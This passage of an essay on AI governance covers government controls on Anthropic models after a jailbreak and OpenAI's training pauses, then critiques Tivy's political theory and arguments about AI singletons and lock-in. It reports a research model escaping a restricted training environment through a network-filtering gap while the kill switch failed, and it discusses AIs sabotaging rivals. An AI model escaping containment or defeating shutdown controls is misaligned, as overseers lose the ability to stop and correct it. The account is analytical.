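The order was much less impressive as a way of directing the technology. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and said the technique had found only minor software flaws that rival models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but outside critics took a similar view of the process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and pointed out that it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold of danger.

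The legal basis was also weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a strained fit. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Trump's own Commerce Department had rescinded it in May 2025.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June and the models returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, a standard the government had lacked when it imposed the controls.

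OpenAI also learned from the episode. In late June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing that Congress never explicitly authorized. It accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants published rules and court review.

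The administration finished its testing framework in August and kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who was allowed to see it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House then declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework is better than its critics fear.

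Tivy could take some comfort from this. An administration that had campaigned against AI regulation was approving individual models within months, without any settled public account of what it wanted. But it had also reversed its methods quickly, which he had thought institutions could no longer do. It still wanted America to lead in AI. The order restricted who could use two finished models, but it didn't tell Anthropic to stop training new ones. Officials were worried about hostile people misusing the models and weren't trying to pull Tivy's lever.

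The government's power also has limits. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Washington could make Anthropic switch off Fable because it ran on computers Anthropic controlled, but it has no such power over copies of a published model on other people's machines.

### When a company stops itself

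The second part of Tivy's lever is the industry's commitment to building AGI. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and in mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding success. On 20 September another research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the model had found a gap in the network filtering and that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

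The pauses show that a company can halt its most valuable work without being ordered to. They were also short, and OpenAI used them to repair its safeguards and showed no sign of reconsidering the goal. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". The leading companies preferred to talk about "pacing".

The failed kill switch is relevant to the idea that halting is the easy part, because a company needs working equipment to stop a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI made these improvements after its earlier arrangements failed twice in one summer.

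OpenAI also wants firmer rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It compares the ideal to the evidence that aviation and nuclear power require, and admits that AI does not yet meet that standard. Nuclear operators have to satisfy a regulator with its own engineers, however depleted its staff, while OpenAI was still writing its own guidelines in September 2026.

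## Should power over technology be concentrated or spread out?

A small number of people decide what goes into the safety rules for AI, whether a regulator or a company writes them. Tivy's "Power Exists" starts from the claim that in every society a few people hold power that shapes everyone else's life, down to the language they use. He doesn't regard this as a fault that a better constitution could correct. Critics have long pointed this out and the power is still there, so he would rather ask how to use it.

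The premise is easy to defend if it means only that every large society has powerful people. But the prime minister of Denmark and the leader of North Korea are both powerful, and much of political theory is about how their power differs.

Tivy asks readers to imagine that they are the ruling elite and personally responsible for the results. This changes their perspective five times. First, they say what they would do about housing or the army instead of criticising whoever decides now. They then notice that somebody responsible for a whole country has different interests from a motorist or a landlord. Next, they have to work out how to keep the country's institutions working together. After that, they ask why they should bother to rule well, and finally they see the whole society as a single self.

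### Local knowledge and central power

The middle change, about political order, matters most for technology. Here Tivy calls it a dangerous fiction that a ruler gives orders and subjects carry them out, which is how the reader has pictured politics until then. He draws his correction from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no planner can collect the knowledge an economy runs on, because it is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises and thousands of firms use less of it without needing to know why.

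Tivy extends this to politics. People can organise themselves, run their own local affairs and deal with the larger institutions around them. A ruler who treats this activity as corruption wastes people's abilities and ends up in conflict with society.

But Hayek had a mechanism for spreading information. The price of tin reflects changes in supply and demand, and a firm that ignores it loses money. Villagers who know that the government is building a road in the wrong place can't signal this through a price. They need a vote, a court, a newspaper or an official who reads their letters. Tivy tells rulers to maintain "information flows" but doesn't say what should carry information that the people at the top don't want to hear.

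Tivy advises rulers to "aggressively centralize" power in some places and apply "a restrained decentralization" in others. The only test he gives for choosing between them is whether a policy maintains and develops political order, which for him includes keeping subordinate institutions subordinate and suppressing rebels. So the ruler hands out power when this strengthens the whole system, and can presumably take it back. Under a federal constitution, by contrast, the central government can't lawfully abolish a province that opposes it.

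Ash Milton, Tivy's fellow editor, gives a fuller version of the idea in Palladium's *Only the State Can Succeed at Decentralization* (2020). He thinks central governments are good at coordination and scale, while local bodies are better at experimenting and using local knowledge. He also thinks each can strengthen the other. China's Communist Party, for example, let special economic zones such as Shenzhen try market methods and then adopted what worked. The argument is Milton's, though Tivy discussed the article with him on a podcast released the same month (Palladium, 2020).

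### Masks in Taiwan

Milton's best example is Taiwan in early 2020. The government banned the export of face masks, took control of domestic supplies and rationed them through pharmacies, using national health insurance cards. It also published how many masks each pharmacy had left. Volunteer programmers, some from the civic hacking community g0v, turned the figures into maps and apps with help from the digital minister, Audrey Tang. Palladium credits the tracking with reducing shortages.

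Tivy's rule fits this case well, although he doesn't apply it himself. It made sense for one authority to allocate masks because people were hoarding them, and to let many programmers try building apps because nobody knew in advance which one people would find useful.

Tivy's rule is less helpful with the rest of Taiwan's response. The government also linked health insurance records to customs and immigration data, and tracked high-risk people in quarantine through their phones. An official might say this power belonged at the centre because it contained the disease, while a citizen might worry about what a later government would do with the records. The rule doesn't settle whose judgement should count, or when the government should give up the power.

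In Taiwan, a court could decide some of this. In 2022 the constitutional court ruled on researchers' use of the health insurance database, a separate matter from the quarantine. It found that the law lacked independent oversight and a proper right to opt out, and gave legislators three years to fix it. On Tivy's account of political order, it's hard to tell whether such a court is performing its function or has stopped being subordinate.

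### A plan without a planning office

In 2021 Tivy told Jarvis that a society needs a theory of where it is going and how to get there, but that the plan "can be distributed throughout society" and still be a plan. The chip industry had something like this for years. Without a ministry in charge, manufacturers and their suppliers published a shared roadmap of the technical targets they expected to reach, so a company making one kind of equipment knew what everyone else would need and when.

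The roadmap worked because the companies all wanted smaller and cheaper chips, but people disagree about whether anyone should build AGI. Spreading a plan among many institutions solves a coordination problem, but somebody must still choose the plan, and Tivy doesn't say who in his remark.

Tivy and Milton returned to the subject that October in a podcast on what Palladium (2021) called "the centralized society". They discussed why societies keep moving towards a model in which the authorities can track everything, despite the psychological strain of living in it. The magazine then devoted a print issue to this theme. In an unsigned introduction, Palladium (2022) claims that the internet, the market and charter cities were all supposed to break up central power, but that centralisation absorbed each in turn.

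Some countries have decentralised since the 1970s, including Spain and Britain, which have both given regions their own parliaments. *Decentralizing for a Deeper, More Supple Democracy* (2015), which reviews research on such reforms, argues that well-designed decentralisation need not weaken the state, including its authority over territory and its ability to uphold the law. If that is right, Tivy's decentralisation may not need to be so restrained.

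### What rulers can't see

The podcast used the word "legible" for a society in which the authorities can track everything. The political scientist James Scott made the term popular in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), where he argued that states simplify the things they govern so that officials can count and control them, and that this often destroys something the officials hadn't noticed. In eighteenth-century Germany, foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew very well, but later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil healthy.

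Tivy accepts much of Scott's argument and blames simplistic models for a great deal of destructive interference. But he adds that imposing official categories on society is often a deliberate and effective weapon, and asks how to use it well. The planners Scott studied mostly thought they were using it well. Scott found that their schemes did the most damage where the state was authoritarian and people were too weak to resist, so his remedy depends on people outside the government being able to refuse.

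Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson similarly argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that people stay free only where a strong society keeps a strong state in check and the two continue to grow together. Tivy draws no real line between state and society, so it's hard to say who would keep the state in check in his scheme.

*The political agenda effect and state centralization* (2020), a theoretical paper by Acemoglu, Robinson and Ragnar Torvik, is more favourable to Tivy. In their model, a national state leads people from different regions and backgrounds to stop asking for favours for their own group and demand public goods they all want. This makes their demands more effective, so centralising the state can also strengthen the people who resist it. Elites can foresee this, which is why, in the model, some prefer a weak or only partly centralised state. Tivy blames weak government on an elite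 that can't hold together, but in this model even a perfectly cohesive elite can choose it.

### Getting rid of bad rulers

Karl Popper complained in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that Plato had led political philosophers to ask who should rule. Popper thought they should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers couldn't do too much damage. Tivy asks Plato's question, and he ends "Power Exists" by praising Plato's attempts to educate rulers. He names no election, court or other procedure for removing an elite that turned out badly.

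Tivy replies in the essay that food, sex and comfortable houses are cheap compared with a state's resources, so a ruler soon runs out of personal wants. The ruler then turns to knowledge, glory, friendship, exploration and other things that are better shared. Pursuing these on a large scale requires capable and prosperous people around him, which gives him a selfish reason to govern well. Tivy admits that this is the least reliable of his five changes, but thinks philosophers can make it more likely by giving rulers a good account of what their power is for.

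Some rulers do seem to think this way, but luxury appeals to rulers more than the argument implies. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for three decades, built palaces in his remote home town and an airport that could take Concorde. The argument also depends on glory being harmless, but Louis XIV, who wanted glory more than comfort, pursued it through wars that impoverished France. Plato himself went to Syracuse to make a philosopher of its young ruler, Dionysius II, but Dionysius exiled Plato's main ally and for a time wouldn't let Plato leave.

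Voters can remove a bad ruler after a few years without having to improve anyone's character, though Tivy could fairly answer that elections also produce bad rulers and that a constitution works only if powerful people choose to obey it. Technology may also make it more dangerous to have no procedure for removing rulers, because a government that can watch everyone will be harder to overthrow. In April 2020, Tivy and the AI analyst Daniel Faggella discussed AI as what Palladium called a "superweapon" for totalitarian control.

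### Why he thinks a singleton would fall apart

Many AI safety researchers have feared, and some have hoped, that a self-improving AGI would become a permanent singleton, a sole ruler that never dies and that nobody can remove. Tivy argues in *God Hates Singletons* (Palladium, 2023) that no agent can stay united or keep its values forever.

Part of his argument is political. Any large system has to divide its work, and the parts acquire interests of their own, as armies and intelligence agencies do. Uncertainty divides it further. A superintelligence that couldn't decide between conventional industry and self-replicating nanotechnology might have to build both to compare them, and the two would then compete for space and resources. A world ruler's factions would lack the foreign enemies that give a country's factions a reason to cooperate, so they would fight each other, and war destroys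 any value that doesn't help somebody win.

Values also go out of date as they succeed. Tivy thinks liberty, for example, was a clear idea in eighteenth-century America but has become ambiguous or even harmful in the society it helped create. If an AI transformed the world quickly, its values would go out of date much sooner.

The other part is mathematical. Tivy draws on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues spent about twenty years looking for an agent that would provably keep its goals. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, published in 1955, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove all of them,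 including the false ones. So the AI can fully trust only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own, and repeating this over many generations would reduce what they can prove.

This obstacle is real, but it is narrower than Tivy's argument requires. He says the same kind of difficulty defeats attempts to make two AIs cooperate by reading each other's code, but Löb's theorem helps in that case. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Yudkowsky and others described programs that cooperate only if they can prove their opponent will cooperate with them. This looks circular, but the theorem guarantees that two such programs will find the proof. Tivy also cites the halting problem, which rules out a general method for predicting whether any given program will stop. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program designed to be easy to check.

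Tivy thinks the instability is good as well as unavoidable. He reasons that the natural process that created people and everything they value must be good, and that war, death and politics prevent anyone from overthrowing it. But the same process created smallpox, which people were right to eradicate. Yudkowsky regards human goodness as a lucky accident of evolution, and Tivy accepts that only a leap of faith could decide between the two views.

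### Copies that don't change their minds

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, had already made the opposite case without relying on such proofs. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years.

The method is mostly careful copying. The institution stores complete AI minds in many places and uses error correction to keep every copy exact. When it faces a difficult decision, it starts a fresh copy of the original, tells it only what it needs to know and asks what to do. It can also brief several copies differently and let them debate, or take a majority vote so that random changes cancel out. It regularly resets its ordinary workers to a state it has already tested.

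This is a good answer to Tivy's point about factions. An intelligence agency becomes a faction partly because its officers have careers and old grudges, and workers who lose their memories every week would struggle to acquire either. Tivy could reply that a department with more machines would still have more influence over the institution, whoever staffed it.

*AGI and Lock-in* concedes more about values going out of date. If AIs store their values as people seem to, in a mixture of habits and intuitions, new experience might change those values. A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid such experience, in the extreme case by halting philosophy or technology altogether. Tivy assumes that a singleton would keep developing quickly, but with no rivals, it could stop without being overtaken.

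The paper claims only that such an institution is feasible. Somebody would first have to solve alignment, and the institution would need unchallenged military and economic power, which it might get if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. Tivy's evidence has a different weakness, because his examples of unstable institutions are all made up of people, who age, quarrel and have to be replaced. He also never says how long a singleton would take to fall apart, and the Ottoman dynasty lasted six centuries before it fell.

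### Many AIs of similar power

A simpler reason there may be no singleton is that no AI gets far enough ahead. If training an improved model takes several months, a developer a few months ahead completes only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals do the same. The rivals could then combine against the leader, as the European powers repeatedly did against Napoleon.

This argument supports Tivy's forecast but doesn't depend on his reasons for it. It works even if AIs are much better than human empires at staying unified, which they may be if they can exchange their internal states directly instead of writing to each other. But it fails if one system improves very fast or finds a way to sabotage the others before they catch up.

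With a balance of this kind, one badly designed AI wouldn't necessarily be fatal, because the others might contain it and engineers could learn from the mistake. In the long run, though, AIs that spent resources on human welfare might lose ground to AIs that didn't. Tivy expects something like this, since he thinks the new forms of life would still live by the law of the jungle.

### Can he want a strong centre and no singleton?

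Within one country, these positions are compatible. "Power Exists" describes the central power as only partly coherent and says rulers must continually renew political order. A national government also has foreign rivals, and Tivy thinks such rivalry holds factions together. Someone can also want a competent government without believing it will last forever. This reconciliation is an inference, since Tivy doesn't compare the two essays himself.

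They are harder to reconcile for the world as a whole. Tivy's August 2023 essay seems to require a permanent ban on AGI, which would need a worldwide enforcer, but by December he was warning against turning caution into "a sort of singleton of humanity". In Palladium he suggests slowing the growth of computing power to give people time to adapt, and making AI systems more careful and easier to correct. He wants "relative continuity" and explicitly gives up on permanent human dominance. Rival governments could agree to a slowdown by treaty without creating a world government, so this position is at least consistent. It is also much less ambitious, and in his 2024 talk Tivy said a slowdown would bring only temporary relief.

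A more serious conflict concerns what people should want. "Power Exists" ends with a society that thinks of itself as a single self and pursues virtue and knowledge together. In "Make Yourself Human Again", Tivy writes that life is "rightly fractious and selfish", and that large collective dreams drain the people who serve them and are too big to keep disciplined. He is criticising people who devote their lives to speeding up AI or preventing doom, and he advises them to build their own power, even in a small domain. But a whole society pursuing virtue and knowledge also looks like a large collective dream.

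His answer to the problem of bad rulers depends on that shared self, which makes the people's good part of the ruler's own. Without it, the ruler has only his private will. The November essay accepts that ambitious people may want insane things and may even cause human extinction, and calls this "part of the game".

Palladium republished "Power Exists" four days before the 2024 talk, which suggests that Tivy had not simply changed his mind. In the talk, he told his audience to follow their own judgments and whims, and to "escape containment like a runaway AI". Citizens would need some way to remove a ruler who took this advice.
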